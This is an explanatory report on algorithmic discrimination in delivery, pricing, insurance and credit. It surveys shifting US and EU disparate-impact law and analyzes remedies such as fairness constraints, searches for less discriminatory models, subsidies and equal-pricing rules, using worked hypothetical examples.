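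The Equal Employment Opportunity Commission (EEOC) stopped investigating claims based only on disparate impact from September 30, 2025, according to DCI Consulting's *More States Uphold Disparate Impact Theory Despite Federal Opposition*. On June 9, 2026, the Office of Legal Counsel concluded that the agency's guidelines were unconstitutional. Its opinion would keep the three steps but make them much easier for employers to satisfy, because an employer would need to show only that a practice was rational, convenient or helpful for a valid business purpose. The opinion does not change Title VII or stop workers from suing, according to National Law Review's *DOJ Concludes EEOC Disparate-Impact Guidelines Violate the Constitution* (2026), and courts may reject its reading.

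Housing law has changed least so far. The Department of Housing and Urban Development proposed in January 2026 to delete its disparate-impact rule under the Fair Housing Act, and in August to change its Title VI rules, according to Husch Blackwell's *FTC Abandons Disparate Impact and "Unfair Discrimination" Enforcement* (2026). Even a final rule would not overturn *Texas Department of Housing and Community Affairs v. Inclusive Communities Project* (2015), in which the Supreme Court accepted disparate-impact claims under the act. In January 2026 the Court also declined to review an appeals court decision that had let such a claim against a mortgage lender proceed, according to Orrick's *U.S. Supreme Court denies certiorari in discrimination case* (2026). The denial left the claim standing but did not endorse the appeals court's decision.

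The law is least certain on credit. For decades the federal rule on lending recognized an "effects test", under which a neutral policy could be illegal unless it served a legitimate business need that the lender could not reasonably meet in a less harmful way. The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau deleted the test, effective July 21, 2026. The National Fair Housing Alliance and others have sued, but Consumer Finance Monitor (2026) reports that they did not ask the court to suspend the change in the meantime, and the written arguments run until January 12, 2027. Lina Khan, a former FTC chair, said in 2024 that every court to face the question had accepted disparate-impact claims in credit. Consumer Finance Monitor nevertheless says the current Supreme Court may well reject them, because the statute lacks the wording that usually supports such claims.

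### The broadband rules

The infrastructure law of 2021 required the Federal Communications Commission (FCC) to write rules for equal access to broadband. The rules the FCC adopted in November 2023 prohibited companies from limiting access because of race, ethnicity, color, religion, national origin or income level, according to Telecompetitor's *Eighth Circuit knocks out Biden-era digital discrimination FCC rules*. They covered unintentional effects as well as intentional discrimination. A pattern like the one The Markup found, with the slowest lines concentrated in poorer neighborhoods, could therefore have led to an investigation without proof that a company meant to exclude anyone.

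The Eighth Circuit, a federal appeals court, struck down the FCC's digital discrimination rules on May 6, 2026. It found that Congress had not authorized liability for unintentional effects and that the FCC had included companies only loosely connected with providing broadband, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Eighth Circuit Vacates the FCC's 2023 "Digital Discrimination" Rule* (2026). The Washington Legal Foundation, which had opposed the rules, reports in *Minnesota Telecom Alliance v. FCC* (2026) that the court reached the first conclusion partly because it read the statute's phrase "based on" as referring to a company's reasons.

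The FCC must still write rules that comply with the decision. Those rules could prohibit a company from choosing areas by household income, but they would be less likely to affect a company that laid fiber wherever it expected the most revenue, even if both companies served the same areas.

### State discrimination laws

California, Illinois, New Jersey and New York have written disparate impact into state law, according to American Banker, but the laws do not all cover the same decisions. New Jersey's rules, finalized in December 2025, apply to housing, lending, employment, contracting and public accommodations, according to the compliance website RiskTemplate (2026). A shop can be a public accommodation in New Jersey, so a resident might be able to challenge a delivery map without proving intent. By contrast, California's supreme court held in 1991, in a case about a landlord's minimum-income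 rule, that the state's general law on discrimination by businesses required intentional discrimination.

The District of Columbia's Human Rights Act is unusually broad. It covers discriminatory effects, and its list of protected characteristics for public accommodations includes place of residence. The attorney general's case against Amazon alleged deception, so it did not test these provisions.

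States have also continued to enforce their lending laws. Steptoe's *CFPB Finalizes Rule Narrowing Fair Lending Regulations* describes a 2025 settlement between Massachusetts and a student lender, partly over AI models that could have harmed Black, Hispanic and non-citizen applicants. According to NFHA (2026), the housing alliance suing over the credit rule, fourteen state attorneys general said in guidance issued in September 2026 that they would keep enforcing civil rights protections.

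### Insurance rules

Federal law leaves most insurance regulation to the states. Colorado's 2021 law, SB 21-169, covers insurers' use of outside data, such as credit scores, homeownership and location, and of models that use such data. Under the law, an insurer discriminates unfairly if the data or model is correlated with a protected attribute, a protected group gets disproportionately bad outcomes, and those outcomes exceed "the reasonable correlation to the underlying insurance practice".

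The last condition could exempt accurate proxies. An insurer whose prices match each district's average losses could argue that the gap is no larger than those losses justify, even where the district is only a proxy for the group, as in the earlier two-district example.

In 2023, Colorado began regulating how life insurers oversee their data and models, and in 2025 it extended the rules to car and health insurers. A separate 2023 draft would require life insurers to estimate applicants' race and investigate further if approval rates or premiums differed between racial groups by at least 5%. Huang and Hooker observe that the tests specified by Colorado and New York measure two different things, proxy discrimination and the gap between groups that remains after controls, although neither state names them. An insurer could therefore pass a test for one and fail a test for the other.

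Under a circular letter that New York's insurance regulator issued in July 2024, insurers must work through the three steps of a disparate-impact claim themselves. The insurer first looks for disproportionate effects on protected groups. If it finds any, it must identify a legitimate, lawful and fair explanation, and then search for a less discriminatory variable or method that would reasonably meet its needs. In a lawsuit, a customer who has never seen the model would have to propose that alternative. The letter is guidance on existing law.

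Like Washington, D.C., and Illinois, California and Michigan restrict the use of location in car insurance. California lets insurers use location but requires them to give more weight to driving record, annual mileage and years of driving experience. Michigan has banned ZIP codes as a pricing factor since 2020 but permits territories approved by its regulator, which an insurer could draw along much the same lines as ZIP codes.

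### Laws on algorithmic pricing

New York's Algorithmic Pricing Disclosure Act of 2025 requires many sellers to display the notice "This price was set by an algorithm using your personal data". It exempts ride-hailing companies that use location data only to calculate a fare from a trip's distance and duration. A company that also used personal data to estimate how much a rider was willing to pay would have to display the notice. Customers cannot tell from the notice whether their price is higher than other people's, or why.

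The FTC proposed a similar policy on August 19, 2026, less than two weeks after it gave up disparate impact. Retail Consumer Products Law's *FTC Proposes Enforcement Policy Statement on Personalized Pricing* (2026) says the agency may treat personalized prices as deceptive or unfair if a company does not clearly disclose the practice, its basis and the data used. A California law in force since January 2026 deals with a different problem, competitors using a shared pricing algorithm to restrain trade.

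A company could comply with all three and still charge more in Black neighborhoods. Disclosure is most useful to customers who can go elsewhere, but the markup rule predicts the highest prices for those who can't.

### Electricity meters out of reach in Bulgaria

European Union law prohibits *indirect discrimination*, which resembles disparate impact. A neutral practice is illegal if it puts people of a particular ethnic origin at a particular disadvantage, unless it pursues a legitimate aim by appropriate and necessary means. The Race Equality Directive applies this test to goods and services in general, so it covers the retail deliveries and fares that US federal law leaves out, but it does not cover discrimination by income.

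The leading case on services is *CHEZ Razpredelenie Bulgaria* (2015). An electricity company had mounted its meters on poles six to seven meters above the ground in a mostly Roma district of Dupnitsa, but at about 1.7 meters elsewhere. The company said this prevented tampering and illegal connections. Anelia Nikolova, who ran a shop in the district and was not Roma, complained that she could not read her meter to check her bills. The EU's Court of Justice held that the ban on ethnic discrimination could protect her too, because she suffered the same disadvantage as her Roma neighbors.

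The court accepted that preventing fraud and protecting the network were legitimate aims. The company had claimed that the tampering was common knowledge, but the court said the company had to prove that the problem existed and explain why the risk was still serious in that district. The Bulgarian court also had to consider whether less restrictive methods would work, since other companies had reportedly put meters back at normal height and used technology to detect tampering.

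Even if no other method worked, the practice would be illegal if the harm to residents was out of proportion to the benefit. The court stressed that the practice was stigmatizing and treated everyone in the district as a suspect, including people who had never tampered with a meter. It left the final decision to the Bulgarian court but strongly suggested that the company could not justify the practice. It also said that the company might have discriminated directly, if it had chosen the district because of ethnic stereotypes.

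This balancing of harm against benefit is the main difference from the US test. If a company has a sufficient business reason and the plaintiff cannot identify a workable alternative, the company generally wins under the three-step US test but can still lose under *CHEZ*.

### One delivery map under the different tests

Suppose the hypothetical grocery company operates in a city with 100,000 Black and 100,000 white residents. Its optimizer uses only order density and distance, and drops every district where a delivery costs more than a cutoff. The resulting map covers 90% of white residents and 45% of Black residents, and earns $50,000 a week. Another map would cover 85% of white residents and 65% of Black residents, and earn $49,000 a week.

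A disparate-treatment claim would fail without evidence of intent. An email showing that a manager chose the cutoff because it would exclude Black districts could provide that evidence.

The three steps might apply if the city were in New Jersey. The disproportionate effect would be easy to show, because Black residents are half as likely to have service, and under a rule of thumb in the 1978 federal hiring guidelines, any ratio below four-fifths suggests a problem. Causation would be harder to show. The company could say that segregation, not its cutoff, had put Black residents far from the depot. Residents could answer that distance only made deliveries more expensive, and that they had no service because of the company's cutoff.

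The company would then point to its costs, which are real. The case would probably depend on the $1,000 difference between the maps. If the alternative must be equally effective, as the Office of Legal Counsel argues, the company wins. If the alternative only has to meet the company's needs reasonably well, as in New York's insurance letter, a 2% loss might not excuse the company.

In the EU, the company would have to prove its cost figures and explain why it rejected the other map. A court could then weigh the lost $1,000 against the harm of leaving 20,000 more Black residents without service, but it would have no fixed percentage to apply.

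None of these tests depends directly on whether the optimizer used a proxy in the strict sense, but that could still matter in the second and third steps. If the demand forecast relied on such a proxy, better demand data would be a less discriminatory alternative that might even raise profit. If every input was already accurate, any alternative would probably lower profit.

### Arguments over liability without intent

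The Office of Legal Counsel's main argument is that disparate-impact liability pushes organizations to make decisions by race. It relies on *Ricci v. DeStefano* (2009). New Haven, Connecticut, discarded the results of a promotion exam because white firefighters had done better, and said it feared a disparate-impact lawsuit. The Supreme Court held that discarding the results was itself illegal discrimination, because the city lacked strong evidence that it would have lost such a lawsuit.

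The opinion also says that even a race-neutral change is intentional discrimination if its purpose is to alter the racial balance. If courts agreed, the grocery company could face a claim from white residents for switching to the second map. In *Inclusive Communities*, however, the Supreme Court accepted that officials may consider race when they look for race-neutral ways to solve a housing problem. A company could also reduce its risk, without classifying any customer by race, by charging for distance instead of refusing service.

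Another objection is that the doctrine has no natural limit because almost every policy affects groups differently. This is true of the first step in a segregated city, where nearly any depot site or cutoff produces some gap, but the later steps are supposed to separate justified policies from unjustified ones. The Office of Legal Counsel says that the EEOC's approach imposes liability for effects alone, but the guidelines it quotes exempt hiring procedures that an employer has validated. A stronger objection is that a company may have to pay for expert studies and lawyers to defend a policy that turns out to be lawful.

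Supporters reply that intent is a poor test for software. Free Press' *The FTC Has Joined the Trump Administration's War on Racial Justice* argues that most models simply reflect people's data and design choices and are not designed to discriminate. An insurer may not know why its model gives weight to a ZIP code, so there is no intent to find. A rule based only on intent also gives companies a reason not to check for disparities, because a record that managers knew about one could become evidence against them.

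The two sides agree on more than their language suggests. The Office of Legal Counsel accepts that a large, unexplained disparity can help "smoke out" hidden discrimination. That would cover masking, but not a proxy that nobody chose deliberately or an openly visible cost difference. Under the office's view, a court looking at Amazon's map of Boston would ask whether the gap at Roxbury pointed to a hidden motive. Under the reasoning in *Griggs*, it would ask whether Amazon needed to leave the neighborhood out, and the company's quick reversal would be evidence that it did not.

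## Remedies that change the objective, and what they cost

The hypothetical grocery company's second map would serve 20,000 more Black residents and earn $1,000 less a week. The company can get an optimizer to produce such a map by changing the inputs, the limits a plan must satisfy, or what counts toward a plan's score. These changes differ in how much they cost and who pays.

### The price of fairness

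Bertsimas, Farias and Trichakis (2011), in *The Price of Fairness*, measure the cost of a fair plan by the share of total benefit it gives up:

price of fairness = (highest possible total − total under the fair plan) / highest possible total.

The second map gives up $1,000 of $50,000, or 2%. In the delivery simulation with three vans and unequal density, nearly equalizing the two regions' service rates meant losing 6.2% of orders.

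Suppose a delivery system can choose between two daily plans. The first serves 100 orders in area A and 50 in area B. The second sends every van to B and serves 100 orders there and none in A. Using the first plan every day gives the highest total, 150 orders a day. Using the first plan two days out of three and the second on the third day gives each area an average of 66.7 orders a day. The total falls to 133.3, so the price of fairness is 11.1%.

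No example with two areas can do worse under the conditions that Bertsimas and colleagues assume. They prove that raising the lowest benefit as far as possible, which here means equalizing the two areas, costs at most

1 − 4n/(n + 1)²

of the total for n areas. The proof requires that the company can mix plans, and that each area would get the same maximum benefit if the company cared about that area alone. For ten areas the bound is 67%, which is too loose to be much use.

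If the maximums differ, requiring equal numbers can greatly reduce total orders, even with two areas. Suppose the vans could serve 100 orders a day in A or 20 in a distant B. Equal numbers would mean 16.7 orders in each, two-thirds fewer in total than the company could serve in A alone.

Calculating the loss from a remedy over a single period can also mislead. *Price of Fairness in Short-Term and Long-Term Algorithmic Selections* (2026) notes that selecting equal shares of two groups can widen the difference between them later, so it limits the difference that remains after a policy has taken effect.

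### Dropping an input

Dropping an input doesn't change the objective, but it forces the company to treat customers alike if they differ only in that input. The grocery company charges fees of $4 in Hilltop and $6 in Riverside, which match its average costs. If it ignored the neighborhood and charged everyone $5, the racial gap in fees would fall from $1.20 to zero. Hilltop's customers would pay $1 more, including the 200 Black customers there, and Riverside's would pay $1 less, including the 200 white customers there.

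The company would then lose $1 on every delivery in Riverside, so a profit-maximizing optimizer would stop deliveries there. A pricing rule can therefore replace unequal prices with unequal service unless there is also a rule about service.

The remaining inputs can also produce disparities between groups. Washington, D.C., bans insurers from pricing by territory, yet Black drivers there still pay much more on average.

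### Choosing among equally accurate models

A company can sometimes narrow a gap between groups without changing its model's inputs or objective. Training usually involves random choices, such as which records to use, so each run produces a slightly different model. Two of these models can be equally accurate overall but select different people. The company can train many models, discard any that are not accurate enough, and use the one with the smallest gap.

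In *Statistical Guarantees in the Search for Less Discriminatory Algorithms*, Hays, Laufer and colleagues (2025) trained thousands of models in the same way on public data about income, employment and mortgages. Across these models, the gap in selection rates often varied by about 20 percentage points, while accuracy almost always varied by less than 5.

They also worked out when a company can reasonably stop looking. It should stop when

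expected reduction in the gap from one more model ≤ cost of training it / value of a one-unit reduction.

If further training costs $10 and the company values a one-point reduction in the gap at $1,000, it can stop once the expected gain is below 0.01 points. The company can't know the expected gain exactly, so the method calculates an upper limit that holds with a chosen probability, such as 95%. A court could check that calculation and infer from where the company stopped how little it valued reducing the gap.

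In these tests, the gains were tiny after about 60 models. Computing for roughly 4 million models cost only an estimated $165. But each model used a sample of only 3,000 records, and Hays and colleagues expect larger datasets to cost more and produce models that differ less.

The model with the smallest gap on the test data may have it only by chance. Laufer, Raghavan and Barocas (2024), in *What Constitutes a Less Discriminatory Algorithm?*, show that a plaintiff can use past records to build a useless rule that is perfectly accurate on the company's old data and has no gap among its recent applicants. They therefore say an alternative should count only if one can reasonably expect it to be at least as accurate, and to have a significantly smaller gap, on new people. Courts must judge whether an alternative meets this standard without a fresh test, because everyone in a lawsuit has already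 seen the data.

Laufer and colleagues also examine two excuses a company might offer. The first is that equality must reduce accuracy. This is true when the groups' real outcomes differ, but only for models above an accuracy threshold that few real models reach. The second is that finding the least discriminatory model is computationally intractable. This is true in general, but a company with full information about the population can efficiently find a model that comes very close.

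Finding such models is harder for outsiders. *Bridging Research Gaps Between Academic Research and Legal Investigations of Algorithmic Discrimination* (2025) says that investigators lack efficient methods for doing so. *Identification and Inference for Algorithmic Frontiers with Selective Labels* (2026) offers a statistical test of whether a better alternative exists. Under its definition, the alternative must be at least as accurate for each group, so a model that closes the gap by making worse predictions for one group doesn't qualify.

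Retraining won't reduce a disparity that comes from accurate distances. But different delivery maps, like different models, can perform almost equally well. Banerjee and colleagues found this for service areas of very different sizes. A company could find the most profitable map, then use the optimizer to find the map with the smallest racial gap among those that earn at least 99% as much. Census data would be enough for this if the company treats everyone at an address alike.

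### A minimum for every area

A minimum service level adds a constraint for each area i,

sᵢ ≥ f,

where sᵢ is the area's service rate and f is the minimum. The company pays through lower profit, and if it has too few vans, customers in other areas lose deliveries.

A higher minimum usually costs more. In a simulation in *Intersectional Fairness in Reinforcement Learning with Large State and Constraint Spaces* (2025), raising the minimum reward for every group narrowed the gaps between groups and lowered the total reward, until every group received the same amount. A company can measure the cost of each increase by rerunning the optimizer. If raising the minimum from 40% to 41% costs $30 a week and raising it from 60% to 61% costs $400, both the company and a regulator can see where the rule becomes expensive.

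If the minimum is too high for the fleet, no plan will satisfy it. A more likely failure is that the company meets the minimum without improving service where it is poor. For example, it could measure the service rate over large areas. If it accepts 80% of 1,000 requests in one district and 10% of 200 in the next, their combined rate is about 68%. It could also meet the minimum by offering deliveries only at inconvenient hours.

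People outside the service area get no protection. *Emerging Optimization Problems for Distribution in Same-day Delivery* (2024), a survey, points out that the fairness model of Chen and colleagues assumes a predetermined service area. A minimum has to apply to the whole city to prevent an exclusion like Roxbury's.

### Weighting the worst-served area

Chen and colleagues gave extra weight to the worst-served region. This is more flexible than setting a minimum for that region, because a minimum can be impossible to meet. Customers in the better-served region bore most of the loss.

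The weight α has no natural value. A company has to try several values and decide which trade-off it prefers, and it can choose a value so small that nothing changes.

The objective also depends only on the lowest service rate. If three areas have rates of 20%, 25% and 80%, raising the second does not improve the objective. The worst-served area may also not be disadvantaged. If it is a rich suburb at the edge of the map, the company may serve it by taking vans from a Black neighborhood with a slightly better rate, which would widen the racial gap.

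### How equality can leave everyone worse off

A company can satisfy a strict equality rule by giving worse service to the people who had the best. Suppose it delivers 80 orders in one area and 40 in another, and a new rule requires equal numbers. Each extra delivery in the second area would lose $5, and each delivery in the first earns $3. Adding 40 deliveries in the second area would cost the company $200, while dropping 40 in the first would cost $120. A profit-maximizing optimizer would drop the 40 deliveries, which would benefit nobody.

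This is called *leveling down*. *The Unfairness of Fair Machine Learning* (Mittelstadt, Wachter and Russell, 2023) objects to it when one group's loss does nothing to help another. By that standard, the delivery simulation did not level down, because the dense region's lost deliveries freed vans for the sparse one. The paper recommends minimum rates instead of equal ones. In the example above, a minimum of 80 orders in each area would rule out the cheap solution.

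Giving extra weight to the worst-off group also avoids the problem, at least where capacity is unlimited. *The Delayed Societal Cost of Unfairness* (2026) models decisions about whom to accept and finds that this weighting lowers neither group's acceptance rate, whereas giving weight to equality can lower the advantaged group's. When the number of vans is fixed, favoring the worst-off group can still reduce service for some people.

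Under a 2022 settlement with the US Justice Department, Meta compares the race and gender of the people who see a housing ad with those of the eligible audience, then adjusts its bids to bring the two closer. *External Evaluation of Discrimination Mitigation Efforts in Meta's Ad Delivery* (Imana, Shen and colleagues, 2025) compares 36 pairs of identical ads, with one ad in each pair run with this system and the other without. In all 18 pairs that measured race, the system cut the mismatch from over 10% of views to under 10%.

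Ads with the system reached 9.82% fewer people on average, and the cost of reaching each person rose by 12.02%. In four of six tests with a hair product ad, the ad reached fewer people in both groups compared. The remedy therefore disadvantaged both advertisers and the people who would otherwise have seen the ads. These were small test ads, and the two ads in each pair ran on separate audiences, so they may have faced different competition from other advertisers.

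Imana and colleagues also tried splitting an ad's budget between groups, which avoided this loss. It reached more people in every group than Meta's system did and cost advertisers less. In a simulation in *On the Societal Impact of Machine Learning* (2025), an equality rule led a platform to show an important ad to fewer men without showing it to more women. Requiring the platform to keep the total number of views constant prevented this.

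The settlement's targets also leave gaps. They count views, so an ad that 100 men see once each and one woman sees 100 times would count as perfectly equal. One target covers only 81% of ads. Exempting the largest 19% could leave out 79% of all views, judging by a sample of political ads. Imana and colleagues do not show that Meta does this, but a delivery company with a target for 81% of ZIP codes could likewise exempt the largest 19%.

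### The same prices for both groups

The effect of requiring equal prices depends on what exactly has to be equal. Strack and Yang (2025), in *Non-Discriminatory Personalized Pricing*, analyze a monopolist that knows the most each customer would pay. Their rule requires both groups to face the same distribution of prices among customers who cost the same to serve. If 10% of one group sees a price of $12, then 10% of the other must see it too. Prices could still differ because of differences in the cost of service, such as those due to distance from a warehouse.

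The seller can comply by pairing each customer in one group with a customer in the other and offering both the same price. If the groups are equally large, the pair would pay up to v₁ and v₂ (with v₁ lower), and each costs c to serve, the most profit the seller can make from the pair is

max{2(v₁ − c), v₂ − c}.

It either charges the lower amount and sells to both, or charges the higher amount and sells to one. In this invented example, each of the four customers costs $2 to serve.

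| Customer | Most they would pay | Price with no rule | Price if offers must match | Price if purchases must match too |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Group L, first | $4 | $4 | $12 (does not buy) | $4 |
| Group L, second | $8 | $8 | $8 | $8 |
| Group H, first | $10 | $10 | $8 | $4 |
| Group H, second | $12 | $12 | $12 | $8 |
| Seller's profit | | $26 | $22 | $16 |

When only the offers have to match, the first customer in group H saves $2. The first customer in group L can no longer buy, although $4 would more than cover the cost. The seller offers that customer a price of $12 only so that it can charge someone in group H the same price.

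Strack and Yang prove that the most profitable rule generally gives no discount to the customers who would pay the most, prices out those who would pay the least, and charges those in between less than their maximum. Members of both groups usually gain something, but a group gains less as its share of the customers grows, because the seller then fits prices more closely to that group.

A stricter rule would also require both groups to buy equally often and to pay the same prices when they do. The seller then ranks each group by what its customers would pay, pairs customers of the same rank, and charges both the lower of their two amounts. Everyone in group L who buys pays their maximum, so the group loses whatever it gained under the weaker rule, and group H gains more. The stricter rule helps the richer group if group L would pay less because it is poorer, but it helps the people it was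 probably meant for if group H would pay more because it has fewer alternatives, like the riders in Southside.

The seller may lose little under the weaker rule. With equally large groups, no costs and one standard pattern of demand, the seller captured at least 95% of the total gains from trade, compared with less than 40% if it had to charge everyone the same price. This is a theoretical result for a seller with no competitors and very good information, so it is not a forecast. The rule also serves a different goal from the discrimination-free price in insurance, which removes an inference about group membership but lets the groups' average prices differ.

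### Subsidizing costly areas

A subsidy changes the company's figures instead of its freedom to choose. If a city pays gᵢ for service to area i, the area's contribution to the company's objective becomes

xᵢ(m·nᵢ + gᵢ − cᵢ).

An area that brings in $900 a week and costs $1,100 to serve becomes profitable with a weekly subsidy of a little over $200. Taxpayers pay the subsidy, and no other customer loses service if there are enough vans.

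Improving service for some people without taking it from others requires money. *Fair Policy Learning under Bipartite Network Interference* (2026) estimates how much for an environmental policy. Giving poorer and richer areas similar benefits, without reducing what the richer ones would have received, required raising the budget from 20% to at least 30%, or from 50% to at least 60%.

The main weakness is that the city does not know the company's costs. If it offers $400 a week for every sparse area, it overpays where $200 would have been enough, and pays for areas the company would have served anyway. Asking several companies to bid the lowest subsidy they would accept would help, but not where only one company could do the job.

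### Serving a whole city or none of it

Under a rule like Amazon's 2016 promise about new regions, the optimizer makes one decision for the whole city instead of a separate decision xᵢ for each neighborhood. The company enters a city only if its profits in some neighborhoods cover its losses in the others.

Suppose two districts would earn the company $500 and $300 a week, and a third would lose it $600. Without the rule, the company serves the first two and earns $800. With the rule, it serves all three and earns $200, so including the third district costs it $600. If the third district would lose $900, the company stays out of the city, which is also leveling down because the other two districts lose a service they could have had.

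The rule is also hard to sustain if it binds only one company, because a rival could undercut that company in the two profitable districts, like the insurer that sells only in North.

### Who should pay

Much of what makes some neighborhoods expensive to serve is older than the companies that now avoid them, and government maps and zoning helped create the problem. That is a good argument for using public money. Taxes can also fall more heavily on people who can afford them, while a coverage rule costs companies that operate near poor areas the most and those that stay away nothing.

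The argument for making the company pay is that only the company can look for a nearly tied map, collect better demand data or move a warehouse, and it would have little reason to do so if the public reimbursed every extra dollar. It may also have caused part of the problem, as when poor service drives customers away. But a company with strong competitors may have no profit to spare, in which case it will raise its prices or leave.

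Other customers often pay for the remedy, whether or not anyone intended it. Meta's advertisers paid for its remedy, and Hilltop's customers would pay for a uniform fee. Such a transfer depends on where people live or what they buy rather than their income, so a poor family in Hilltop would help pay for a rich family's deliveries in Riverside. Its practical advantage is that no legislature has to vote for the money every year.

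US regulators have been inconsistent about how much cost a company must accept to adopt a less discriminatory policy. As Hays and colleagues recount, the housing department said in 2020 that companies need not accept "materially greater costs". In 2023 it said an alternative would not fail "simply because there will be some amount of increased cost". Court decisions suggest that companies need not bear large costs but cannot reject an alternative merely because it adds some cost.

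The cause of the gap settles part of the dispute. If a company used past spending to measure need, or forecast demand from areas it had never served, it made the error itself, and correcting it may even raise profit. It is reasonable to expect a company to give up 1% or 2% of profit when another plan is nearly as good. Where service really would lose a lot of money, a mandate is likely to drive the company out, and public funding is the better choice. Residents would then depend on a budget that can run out, as the federal subsidy for poor households' internet bills did in 2024.
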